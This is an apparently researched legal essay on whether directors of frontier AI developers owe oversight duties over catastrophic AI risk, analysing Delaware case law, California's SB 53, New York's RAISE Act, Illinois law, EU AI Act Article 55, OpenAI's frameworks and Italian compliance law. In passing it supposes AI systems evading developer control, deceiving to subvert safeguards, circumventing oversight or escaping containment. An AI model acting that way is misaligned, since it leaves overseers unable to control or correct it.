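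Glasscock expressly left open whether the duty of oversight covers business risk. He assumed for the sake of argument that directors had a duty to act on cybersecurity, and found no bad faith. He wrote that no Delaware case had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could envision "an extreme hypothetical" in which it might happen. Some lawyers have read the decision as going further than it did. The heading of Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Chancery Court Rejects Caremark Liability for Failure to Oversee Cybersecurity Risk* (2022) places business risk under the business judgment rule even when it is mission-critical. Most cases may turn out that way.

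### The argument that AI safety is mission-critical

The wording of the leading cases does not limit the duty to legal compliance. Allen's formula in *Caremark* also covered information about business performance. The Delaware Supreme Court's definition of bad faith, which Chandler quotes, lists an intention to break the law separately from an intentional failure to act "in the face of a known duty to act". Chandler wrote that directors could show bad faith by consciously disregarding an obligation to be "reasonably informed about the business and its risks". In *Marchand*, obeying the food regulations was not enough, so the directors apparently had to watch for contamination as well as for breaches of the rules.

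Petrin thinks *Marchand* and later cases may make it easier to bring claims about AI that is central to a company's business. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, goes further and uses the SolarWinds decision to identify a kind of mission-critical risk that does not depend on binding law. On this reading, a risk qualifies if the company relies on the activity to an extraordinary degree, the threat is widespread, and voluntary standards indicate that boards should address it. The paper also suggests that AI could be an example of Glasscock's extreme hypothetical.

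A frontier developer would probably meet all of these conditions, because its business depends on its models, the dangers are common to the whole industry, and the US standards agency NIST has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. But the decision gives only limited support for a claim against the developer's directors. Glasscock called cybersecurity mission-critical and still dismissed the claim, partly because the guidance was voluntary. A risk's importance to the company doesn't establish what its directors knew.

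Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post from March 2026, makes a more detailed argument about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes its own code or training methods so that each version is better at producing the next. The post is about systems that do this with little human review. If one of them underlies all of a company's products, a failure could affect every product at once, so a diversified company such as Alphabet could not dismiss the problem as local.

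The author does not expect directors to understand the system's architecture, but they should require managers to tell them whether people approve the changes the system makes to itself and whether the company keeps tamper-proof records of those changes. If managers turn off these records to speed up the system, they lose the information they need to report to the board. A board that never asked whether the records existed might have let managers remove its only means of oversight.

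The paper concedes that no court has yet treated control of these systems as mission-critical and that nobody has brought such a case. A gap in governance would not be enough to prove bad faith. Shareholders would need evidence that someone had warned the directors about the risk, ideally by telling them that particular design choices would make the system impossible to monitor, and that the directors had gone ahead without requiring adequate controls.

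That example is convincing, but the author's argument about cost is weaker. The author reasons that companies leave out monitoring because it is expensive, so the omission is deliberate and bad faith is easier to establish. Directors regularly save money on one function to spend it on another, and the business judgment rule exists to protect such choices. A deliberate choice is in bad faith only if the directors know that their duty forbids it.

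The author also advises company lawyers to present the control of these systems to boards as a matter of safety and compliance rather than business risk. This is sensible where a law applies, as California's new statute does to the largest developers, but without such a law it may change only what the risk is called.

### The case against extending the duty

Opponents could first challenge that label. Nearly every product can hurt someone, and a good lawyer can describe almost any large loss as a failure of safety. Families lost their homes because of subprime mortgages. The victims of the SolarWinds attack included the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, so the shareholders could have called it a failure of national security. If renaming a risk removed it from the board's discretion, shareholders would rename the risk after every serious loss.

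The earlier cases involved ice cream makers and aircraft manufacturers, which work under detailed rules and have their factories inspected. A food company's directors know that the law requires clean plants, so a judge can infer something about their state of mind if they never ask about listeria. Directors of AI companies have much less regulation to guide them. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), which is mainly about companies that use AI, warns that directors have no regulatory baseline for judging when their oversight is sufficient. The law firm concludes that boards should be careful, but the lack of a baseline also helps to defend them. When experts disagree about which tests predict danger, a board that requires none of them may be foolish without knowing that it is failing in its duty.

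To hold a board liable for failing to monitor a danger that no law regulates, a judge would have to decide what a reasonable board would have monitored and how often, which is the test for negligence. Bad faith would then mean falling short of a standard the judge set after the accident, and the charter clauses that protect directors from paying damages for carelessness would become almost useless. If legislators want AI companies to monitor catastrophic risks, they can write a rule that every developer can read in advance.

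These objections are strong against a claim that the directors accepted too much danger, but weaker against a claim that they never tried to learn about it. A judge can find that a board never received or asked for a report about dangerous abilities without deciding how capable a model should be or how many tests are enough. The judge would still have to infer that the directors knew they were neglecting their job, so bad faith would remain distinct from negligence.

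### What would decide the question

The disagreement depends first on whether company law can itself create the "known duty to act", or whether only a statute or regulation can. The wording of the cases suggests that company law can, but their results suggest that it can't, since Glasscock observed that viable claims had historically involved a violation of law.

Even if Delaware's duty of oversight covered dangers that no law regulates, it would have limited effect. If no law regulated mine safety, a mining company's directors might know that gas was building up underground and keep digging because they honestly thought the company would profit. Delaware law would probably protect that decision, however callous it was. A duty to stay informed would not help the shareholders, because the directors were informed. Directors would breach the duty only if they knowingly avoided finding out about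 the gas, or received a warning and consciously refused to consider it. Similarly, the duty might require an AI developer's directors to learn what their models can do, but it would rarely stop them from releasing a dangerous model that no law prohibited.

The other disputed premise is that judges can identify the risks that deserve this treatment without also judging how much risk is acceptable. They could limit the duty to dangers that might kill many people, arise from the company's main activity, and already appear as serious in the company's own documents. That limit would exclude Citigroup's losses and most product defects. A judge would then ask only whether the board had honestly tried to set up a way of hearing about the danger. This test seems workable, although a board could satisfy it with a fairly modest committee.

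A Delaware judge would probably avoid the question if possible, as Glasscock did, by assuming that a duty exists and asking whether the directors acted in bad faith. A board with some reporting on these dangers would usually win on that ground, so the scope of the duty would matter most at a company whose board had none.

### What a developer's own warnings would prove

AI developers have published unusually frank statements about the dangers of their products. Citigroup's shareholders relied on newspaper articles and other companies' failures as warning signs, but shareholders of OpenAI or Anthropic could point to the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which their own company's chief executive signed.

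A general warning that AI could be catastrophic would show only that the directors knew of the danger. Chandler held that the Citigroup directors' awareness of a worsening market did not show that they consciously ignored any obligation. The AI warning has the same weakness, because it does not show whether a particular company has stopped testing its models. It would be most useful as evidence where the board had no reporting system at all. If a company has told the public that its technology might kill millions of people, a judge could reasonably infer that its directors knew they needed reports on the subject.

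A safety framework could provide better evidence. Suppose it says the company will add certain safeguards before releasing a model that can help a beginner make a pathogen. The directors learn that a new model has shown that ability in testing and that the safeguards are not ready, and they allow the release without discussing it. They would struggle to claim they had not understood the test result, because the company had decided in advance what such a result would mean.

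Failing to follow the framework would still not be a breach in itself. Citigroup's shareholders relied on the written responsibilities of a board committee, and Chandler replied that the "aspirational standard" in a company's internal documents does not determine directors' liability. A board that openly changed its framework before the release and recorded its reasons would probably be exercising business judgment. Its position would look much worse if it said nothing and left the old promises on the company's website.

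Like any other red flag, an earlier incident that a developer has disclosed would have to resemble the later harm. The shareholders argued that Citigroup's involvement in the Enron accounting scandal should have made its directors more alert to risky mortgages. Chandler rejected this argument because the two problems were unrelated. He contrasted Citigroup's situation with a case in which the earlier investigation had concerned the same billing practices.

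Share offerings create another record, because American securities law requires a majority of directors to sign the registration statement, which describes the main risks to the business. Directors who signed one that mentioned a loss of control over AI would find it hard to deny knowing of that risk. Their signatures would prove little else, since lawyers write the risk sections to cover almost everything that could go wrong. Chandler cites a Delaware Supreme Court ruling that approving financial reports does not by itself show that directors knew of illegal conduct.

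Using published warnings against directors could also discourage companies from publishing them. A court could reduce this problem by accepting the warnings as evidence that the board knew of the danger, but requiring separate proof that the directors knowingly failed to monitor it.

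## Which statutes make catastrophic-risk management a legal obligation?

Two laws already make catastrophic-risk management a legal obligation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law takes effect in stages from the same day. These laws bind companies and create no new liability for individual directors, but they matter to directors because a board must try to keep its company within the law. The American statutes mostly require a developer to write down how it will manage catastrophic risk and then do what it wrote, so the company itself decides much of what it is legally required to do.

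### From a broken promise to a broken law

Nobody disputes that Delaware's duty of oversight covers legal compliance, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers dangers that no law regulates. Once a statute requires a developer to manage catastrophic risk, the board needs a way to find out whether the developer is complying, and a shareholder who sues over the board's oversight does not have to ask the court to extend the duty. A report of noncompliance warns the directors of illegality, which is the kind of warning Delaware judges take most seriously.

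Suppose a developer has promised to test whether each new model can help a beginner make a pathogen, and managers skip the test to meet a launch date. Under the Citigroup decision, breaking a promise in an internal company document does not in itself make directors liable. But if the promise is in a framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow, skipping the test breaks California law. Directors who learn of this and deliberately let it continue are much closer to the position of Massey's directors, whose shareholders accused them of tolerating violations of mine-safety law.

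Stanford Law School's post on self-improving AI argues that, for developers covered by SB 53, the board's duty arises from the need to comply with the statute, so a shareholder need not infer it from how central AI is to the business. That would remove one of the obstacles in the SolarWinds case, where the official guidance on cybersecurity was not binding. The argument is convincing, although no court has tested it.

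A shareholder who uses the statute to show illegality must still prove that the directors acted in bad faith. A release that follows the framework exactly is still a business decision, even if it ends in disaster. After the Blue Bell case, however, filing every document on time doesn't prove that the directors are monitoring anything.

German law allows the same step, since the duty in the Siemens judgment was also to make sure the company obeyed the law. The AI Act is now such a law for any company that sells a frontier model in the European Union.

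### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Most of the Act would therefore not apply to a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing, though the Italian test of adequacy would treat it more strictly.

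The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
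- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition sets a fairly low threshold for harm, since a bad train crash can injure 50 people, but it covers few ways of causing that harm. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down hospital computers and directed every step, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because humans supervised it. Stock market losses do not count as property damage. The definition does cover a model's development, storage and internal use as well as its release, so it includes dangers that arise before a developer has a product.

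A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, its response to incidents and the risks of internal use. The ninth subject is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". This is the closest the framework provision comes to requiring developers to organise themselves adequately, and it is very general. It does not require a board committee, independent safety staff or anyone with power to stop a release. A developer could probably satisfy it with a short paragraph about management oversight and legal reviews.

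SB 53 requires developers to write a framework and follow it, but sets no limit on how much risk a model may pose. A developer that breaks ambitious commitments violates the law, even if it is safer than one that complies by keeping modest commitments. In its findings, the legislature explains that the leading developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but reported unevenly, and that it wanted more transparency. It also says that safety will depend on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the operative sections contain no general duty of care.

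The Act mentions directors only in its whistleblower rules. A large developer must give employees who work on the risk of serious incidents an anonymous way to report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. This requirement creates a system for reporting to the board, and it could matter more for oversight claims than the framework. Vague reports protected Boeing's directors in the door-plug case, but they would be less of an obstacle here, because the company would have to tell the board if an employee complained that it had skipped a required test. If the company never passed on such complaints, it would be violating the statute, and a shareholder could ask why the board had not noticed.

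The state also receives information that the public does not see. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". The theft of a model or the loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model escaped and damaged only computers, the developer would have to report it only if the damage reached the catastrophic level, or if the model had used deception to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count.

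Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the revenue threshold, so the fine alone gives a board little reason to act. A finding that the company broke the law is more useful to a shareholder than the fine.

### New York, Illinois and the threat of federal pre-emption

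New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the Act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten subjects almost word for word.

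New York's law differs from California's in only a few ways, but they could matter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it, so a one-paragraph account of internal governance would be easier to challenge in New York. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules and require further reports, and developers need its agreement to use a different schedule for their internal-use summaries. But the New York law has no counterpart to California's quarterly whistleblower reports to directors.

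The RAISE Act also gives private parties no right to sue over violations. This probably does not prevent shareholders from relying on a violation in a derivative suit, because such a suit enforces a duty that directors owe the company under Delaware law, and the Act expressly leaves existing rights and remedies intact.

The Illinois governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and governance processes, identify material deviations from the statute and make recommendations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The other two states don't require an independent check of how a company describes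 its governance. An Illinois audit report that found the controls deficient would also be a clear warning if it reached the board. The framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under a bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026, an outside verifier would report every year on whether a developer had complied with its framework and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the verifier's findings (New York State Senate, 2026). The developer could not make the verifier's pay depend on the result.

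Federal law could override all three state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What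 the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though a federal standard is possible.

The effect on directors would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress suspended them without replacing them, American boards would return to the uncertain position of SolarWinds' directors. A federal duty of care would probably strengthen the board's duty, because a company could then break the law by managing a risk badly even if it had followed its own framework. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) takes a position between these two, calling for a national framework built on the emerging consensus in the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology describes this as a proposal to codify them federally. It would preserve the legal basis for the board's duty and still let each company write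 most of its own obligations.

California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The second exception could matter for developers that work closely with the military or intelligence services.

### Europe's demand for a structure

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in California because it includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of victims.

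Providers must test their models using state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The duty to mitigate comes closer to requiring a particular result than anything in the American laws, because a company cannot satisfy it simply by following a weak plan. But the article does not define how much risk may remain.

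The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with Article 55. Signatories can rely on it to show compliance, while companies that do not sign must show that they have other adequate means of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the part that covers these risks.

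In that chapter, signatories commit to allocating responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, across four roles. The board, one of its committees or another suitable independent body oversees the company's management of these risks. Executives own the risks that arise in their parts of the business. Someone senior who does not also run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work. An internal auditor or outside assessor checks it. The people in each role must have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories also commit to a healthy risk culture, in which employees can challenge decisions without fear of retaliation.

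This is the most specific board-level duty in any of these texts, and it is close to what the Munich court found missing at Siemens. The Code still lets the company decide how many people are enough and how much risk is acceptable. A signatory sets its own risk tiers and criteria, justifies them to the European Commission's AI Office, and commits not to proceed with a model that fails those criteria.

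The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or remove it from the market. For models already on sale before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The changes to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concern other parts of the law and would not alter Article 55.

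| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Unspecified governance practices; quarterly whistleblower reports to directors | Unspecified governance practices, described in detail | Under the Code, assigned responsibilities and resources up to board level |
| Document | Published framework; report on each new model | Same | Framework and model reports for the AI Office |
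| Result | The company follows its own framework | Same | Systemic risk mitigated, with no fixed level in the Act |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

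A Delaware board should probably treat a breach of the AI Act like a breach of American law, because a company is not allowed to knowingly break the law of a country where it does business. For a developer with annual revenue of 10 billion euros, a fine under the Act could reach 300 million euros, enough to make a derivative suit worth bringing.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has followed its voluntary Preparedness Framework since 2023. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of California's law and the European Code. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The company said that the new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific regulations, and that it continues to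 follow both frameworks.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new document "a watered-down version" of the old one. It objects that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 only if it breaks the new, weaker document. The first four rows of the table show the differences the campaign identified, and the last two show where the new document is broader.

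| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of capability | Further development stops | No promise to stop development |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | Makes recommendations that inform the decision |
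| Models used only inside the company | Included | Included in some cases |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage |
| Manipulation of public opinion or elections | Not among the risks it tracks | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |

The difference over stopping development mattered in practice within months. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI classified its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities. As the model approached that level, the company paused some of its training and evaluation work. The pause supports OpenAI's claim that the Preparedness Framework still guides its decisions. But in August OpenAI restarted its largest training run before it had updated the framework with safeguards for models at the critical level. Even if the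 restart broke the Preparedness Framework, the legal document does not contain the commitment that was broken.

California law may bind OpenAI only to the narrower document, but this is less clear than either side suggests. The text of SB 53 gives the company's position some support, since it requires a developer to comply with "a" frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has designated the new document as that framework. The law also encourages disclosures beyond the minimum, which companies might stop making if each one became enforceable.

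California's attorney general would have several replies. The Act defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. The new document also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs releases, so a court might treat that appendix as part of the legal framework. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's management of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, that statement could be illegal even if failing to follow the framework was not.

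The last argument is the strongest, but under it OpenAI would be liable only for deception and would not have to keep the promise. A company can avoid liability by announcing that it has changed its policy, or by showing that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI's reading of the duty to comply is probably right, so the critics are largely right about its effect.

OpenAI's narrower document might fall short of the law. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The document covers internally used models only in some cases, and only for that risk. An attorney general could argue that "including" makes that risk one example, and that the framework must also address others, such as an employee using an unreleased model to design a weapon. The optional wording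 about outside experts is easier to defend in California, where the company need only describe its approach.

OpenAI describes the published document as a public summary of the safety and security framework it maintains under the EU's Code, so the full version may contain stricter commitments that outsiders cannot read. OpenAI has also made its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code and assigned oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes" to that subsidiary's board. This makes clear which board is responsible for the Code's board-level commitment, but the directors in Ireland may have little influence over what OpenAI trains in San Francisco. Under the document, material updates go to the same board and to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The document assigns no task to the board of the public benefit corporation, whose directors owe Delaware's duty of oversight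 for the main business.

If those directors learned that managers had broken the Frontier Governance Framework, they would now know of a violation of California law. Ignoring a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework would look more like the breach of internal policy in *Citigroup*, and directors who learned of it could probably decide to overlook it as a matter of business judgment.

The law also lets a company lower its own legal standard easily. Under SB 53, a developer can materially change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Managers could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the published version remains binding until the company replaces it, but the text does not settle this. A second bill in the New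 York State Senate (2026) would set minimum standards for frameworks, so that a company could no longer reduce its legal obligations just by committing to less in its framework.

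## What do courts and prosecutors accept as an adequate compliance programme?

Courts and prosecutors accept a programme that is based on the company's own risks, gives independent people enough money and authority to act, and improves after it fails. Officials in the United States, Italy and the United Kingdom have described these requirements in some detail, because a company in each country can reduce or escape punishment for an employee's crime if its programme was good enough. Delaware judges, by contrast, mostly ask whether the directors tried to have an adequate programme.

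The two bodies of law have been connected from the start. Allen set out the duty of oversight in *Caremark* partly because federal sentencing rules had begun to offer lower fines to companies with effective compliance programmes. He thought any rational director acting in good faith would take that into account.

The criteria concern crime, and most of what could go wrong at a frontier developer is not yet a crime. A breach of SB 53, for example, leads to a civil penalty, although Italy created an AI safety offence in September 2026. A court that used these criteria to judge a developer's safety structure would therefore usually be reasoning by analogy.

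### The American sentencing discount

Under American federal law, a company is guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if it had forbidden them. A compliance programme is no defence, but it can reduce the fine. Section 8B2.1 of the US Sentencing Guidelines, which advise judges on punishment, requires the company to use due diligence against crime and to promote a culture of obeying the law. At a minimum, it must:

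1. have standards and procedures for preventing and detecting crime;
2. have a board that understands the programme and oversees it, a senior manager who is responsible for it, and someone who runs it day to day with adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board;
3. make reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of authority;
4. train its directors, managers and staff;
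5. monitor and audit the programme, evaluate it periodically, and let employees report concerns without fear of retaliation;
6. reward compliance and discipline those who break the rules or fail to take reasonable steps against crime;
7. respond to any crime it discovers and change the programme if necessary.

The company must also assess its risks periodically and adjust all seven elements to the results. Under the official commentary, a large company should have a more formal programme than a small one, and failing to follow industry practice counts against a company. A developer that skipped a precaution all its competitors took would therefore start at a disadvantage.

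To calculate a fine, the judge first sets a base amount, often the company's gain from the offence or the loss it caused. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 and determines two multipliers for the base amount. If the base amount is $10 million, a score of 5 gives multipliers of 1 and 2, so the fine ranges from $10 million to $20 million. An effective compliance programme takes three points off the score. At a score of 2, the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.8, and the range falls to between $4 million and $8 million.

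A company loses the discount if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime. It usually also loses the discount if senior managers took part in the crime or deliberately ignored it. It can keep the discount despite their involvement if its head of compliance reports directly to the board, the programme caught the offence before outsiders were likely to, the company reported it promptly and no compliance manager was involved. Direct access to the board matters because a compliance officer who can report only to the chief executive can do little if the chief executive is involved in the misconduct.

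Hardly any company has received the discount. In a 2022 review, the US Sentencing Commission found that 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced in federal courts since 1992, or about 0.2%, had received it. Nearly 90% had no compliance programme. These figures are weak evidence of how often good programmes help, because prosecutors may decline to charge a company with a convincing programme or agree to a settlement, which makes it less likely to reach sentencing. Because the discount is so rare, judges have said very little about what makes a programme effective, and most of the detail has come from prosecutors.

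### Three questions from the Justice Department

Federal prosecutors consider a company's programme both at the time of the offence and when they decide whether to charge. The Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, organises their inquiry around three questions:

- Is the programme well designed?
- Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with adequate resources and authority?
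- Does it work in practice?

Morgan Stanley's case in 2012 shows what can satisfy prosecutors. Garth Peterson, a managing director in the bank's property business in China, evaded its controls to enrich himself and a Chinese official. The US Department of Justice prosecuted Peterson but not the bank. It noted that Morgan Stanley had trained Peterson on US anti-bribery law seven times and reminded him of it at least 35 times, and that its compliance staff regularly checked transactions and audited particular employees. The bank had also reported the matter itself and cooperated, so the programme was not the only reason for the decision.

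In 2021 Boeing avoided prosecution over the 737 MAX by promising, among other things, to improve its compliance programme. In May 2024 the Department of Justice told a federal court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed. Two years later, the Delaware court dismissed the door-plug suit. The two findings are consistent, because the prosecutors were concerned with fraud and the Delaware judge with safety. But they illustrate that a test of whether a company's controls work is much harder to pass than a test of whether its directors acted in bad faith.

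In September 2024 the Department added questions about AI. Prosecutors now ask whether a company has assessed the risks of the AI it uses, including deliberate misuse by insiders, and whether its ordinary risk management covers them. They also ask what human decision-making the company measures the AI against, who is accountable for the AI, and how quickly the company could detect and correct decisions that conflict with its values. The Department wrote these questions for companies that use AI in their business or compliance work. The most useful addition for developers may be a more general one, under which prosecutors compare the money and technology a company devotes to finding market opportunities with what it devotes to detecting risks. At a developer, they could compare computing power in the same way.

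### The Italian organisational model

In 2001, Legislative Decree 231 made Italian companies punishable when a manager or employee commits one of a list of offences in the company's interest or to its advantage. The list at first covered mainly corruption and fraud, and LaMiaFinanza's *La riforma del D.Lgs. 231/2001* (2026) describes how legislators later added environmental crimes, deaths caused by breaches of workplace safety law and many other offences.

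A company can defend itself with an "organisational model", which is a compliance programme in the sense used here. The model must identify the activities in which crimes could occur, lay down procedures for taking decisions in those areas, and include penalties for people who ignore it. If a senior manager committed the offence, article 6 of the decree requires the company to prove that:

- it had adopted and effectively applied a suitable model before the offence;
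- it had given a supervisory body with independent powers the task of checking and updating the model;
- the offender got around the model by fraud;
- the supervisory body had not neglected its work.

This supervisory body, the *organismo di vigilanza*, is separate from the statutory auditors, although a company may give the auditors this role. Courts have decided cases on whether the body was independent. After a fire at ThyssenKrupp's Turin steelworks killed seven workers in 2007, Italian courts convicted the company and several managers. One member of the supervisory body was the manager responsible for safety, so he was supposed to check his own department. ThyssenKrupp had also put off spending on fire protection at the plant because it planned to close it.

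The Court of Cassation's *Impregilo* ruling of 2022 concerned the use of hindsight in judging a compliance model. The chairman and chief executive of Impregilo, a construction company, had given investors misleading information about a subsidiary's finances. Staff had prepared the figures under the company's procedures, and the two men altered them before publication. A compliance model's failure to stop such an offence does not by itself prove that the model was unsuitable. If it did, no company could ever use the defence, since it only matters after an offence.

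The Court rejected it. A judge must ask whether, before the offence, a suitable model would have removed or reduced the danger of that kind of crime. A model that follows an industry association's guidelines is not guaranteed to be found adequate, but a judge who finds it inadequate must identify the better precaution it lacked. The Court also refused to require the supervisory body to approve executives' statements in advance, because that would involve that body in running the company. LaMiaFinanza summarises the resulting case law as making the company liable only for a specific organisational defect that contributed to the offence.

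For an AI developer, this would mean that a model's escape does not by itself prove that the containment procedures were inadequate. By the same reasoning, a developer's structure should count as unsuitable if it has no way of detecting an escape, even if no model has ever tried to escape.

A government bill that the cabinet approved on 4 August 2026, and that still needed Parliament's approval, would write much of this into the decree. The prosecution would have to identify the defect and show how it was connected to the crime, and compliance models that followed recognised guidelines would be presumed adequate unless shown otherwise. Italy's association of criminal lawyers objected that the bill did not clearly oblige judges to use only the knowledge available before the offence. The presumption may be a bigger problem for AI, because guidelines become outdated quickly and companies would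 have less reason to do more than the guidelines require.

Prosecutors examine these compliance models after a crime, while article 2086 of the Italian Civil Code applies to the company's organisation from the start. In *Riflessi della compliance digitale in ambito 231*, Nisco treats the rewriting of that article as the culmination of a trend that links the models to directors' duties to organise the company.

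### Italy's new offence of omitting AI safety measures

Article 437-bis of the Italian Criminal Code has been in force since 30 September 2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It punishes people who fail to adopt the technical safety measures or human oversight required for high-risk AI systems, if the failure endangers life or safety. It also punishes people who unlawfully alter such systems.

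Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, explains the offence using the draft that the government sent to Parliament. The offence covers the design, training, production, sale and professional use of a system, so it can apply before anyone outside the company has used the product. The omission must have caused a concrete danger, but nobody has to be hurt. Gross negligence is enough, though it carries a lower sentence. The final text also has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight.

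The basic sentence is one to five years in prison, rising to two to eight years if the omission endangers the security of the state. A catastrophe would endanger the public at large, and the two accounts differ on the sentence for that. Rinaldini describes a draft that set it at two to eight years, while NT+ Diritto reports that the final decree sets it at one to five.

The offence enters Decree 231 through a new article, 25-vicies, so the company can be punished too. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* gives savings on safety and a faster launch as examples of the kind of advantage that would make the company liable. The draft set the fine at 600 to 1,000 "quotas". A judge sets the value of each quota between about €258 and €1,549, so the fine would total roughly €155,000 to €1.55 million. That would matter little to a large developer, which would care more about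 the other sanctions. These include the suspension of licences and a ban on contracts with public bodies, but not a complete ban on doing business.

As Rinaldini points out, Decree 231 also lets a court hold a company liable even when nobody can identify the individual offender. This could matter a lot for AI, where dozens of people may have shaped the part of a system that failed. A company could otherwise avoid responsibility by dividing the work so finely that no single person had omitted anything they were required to do.

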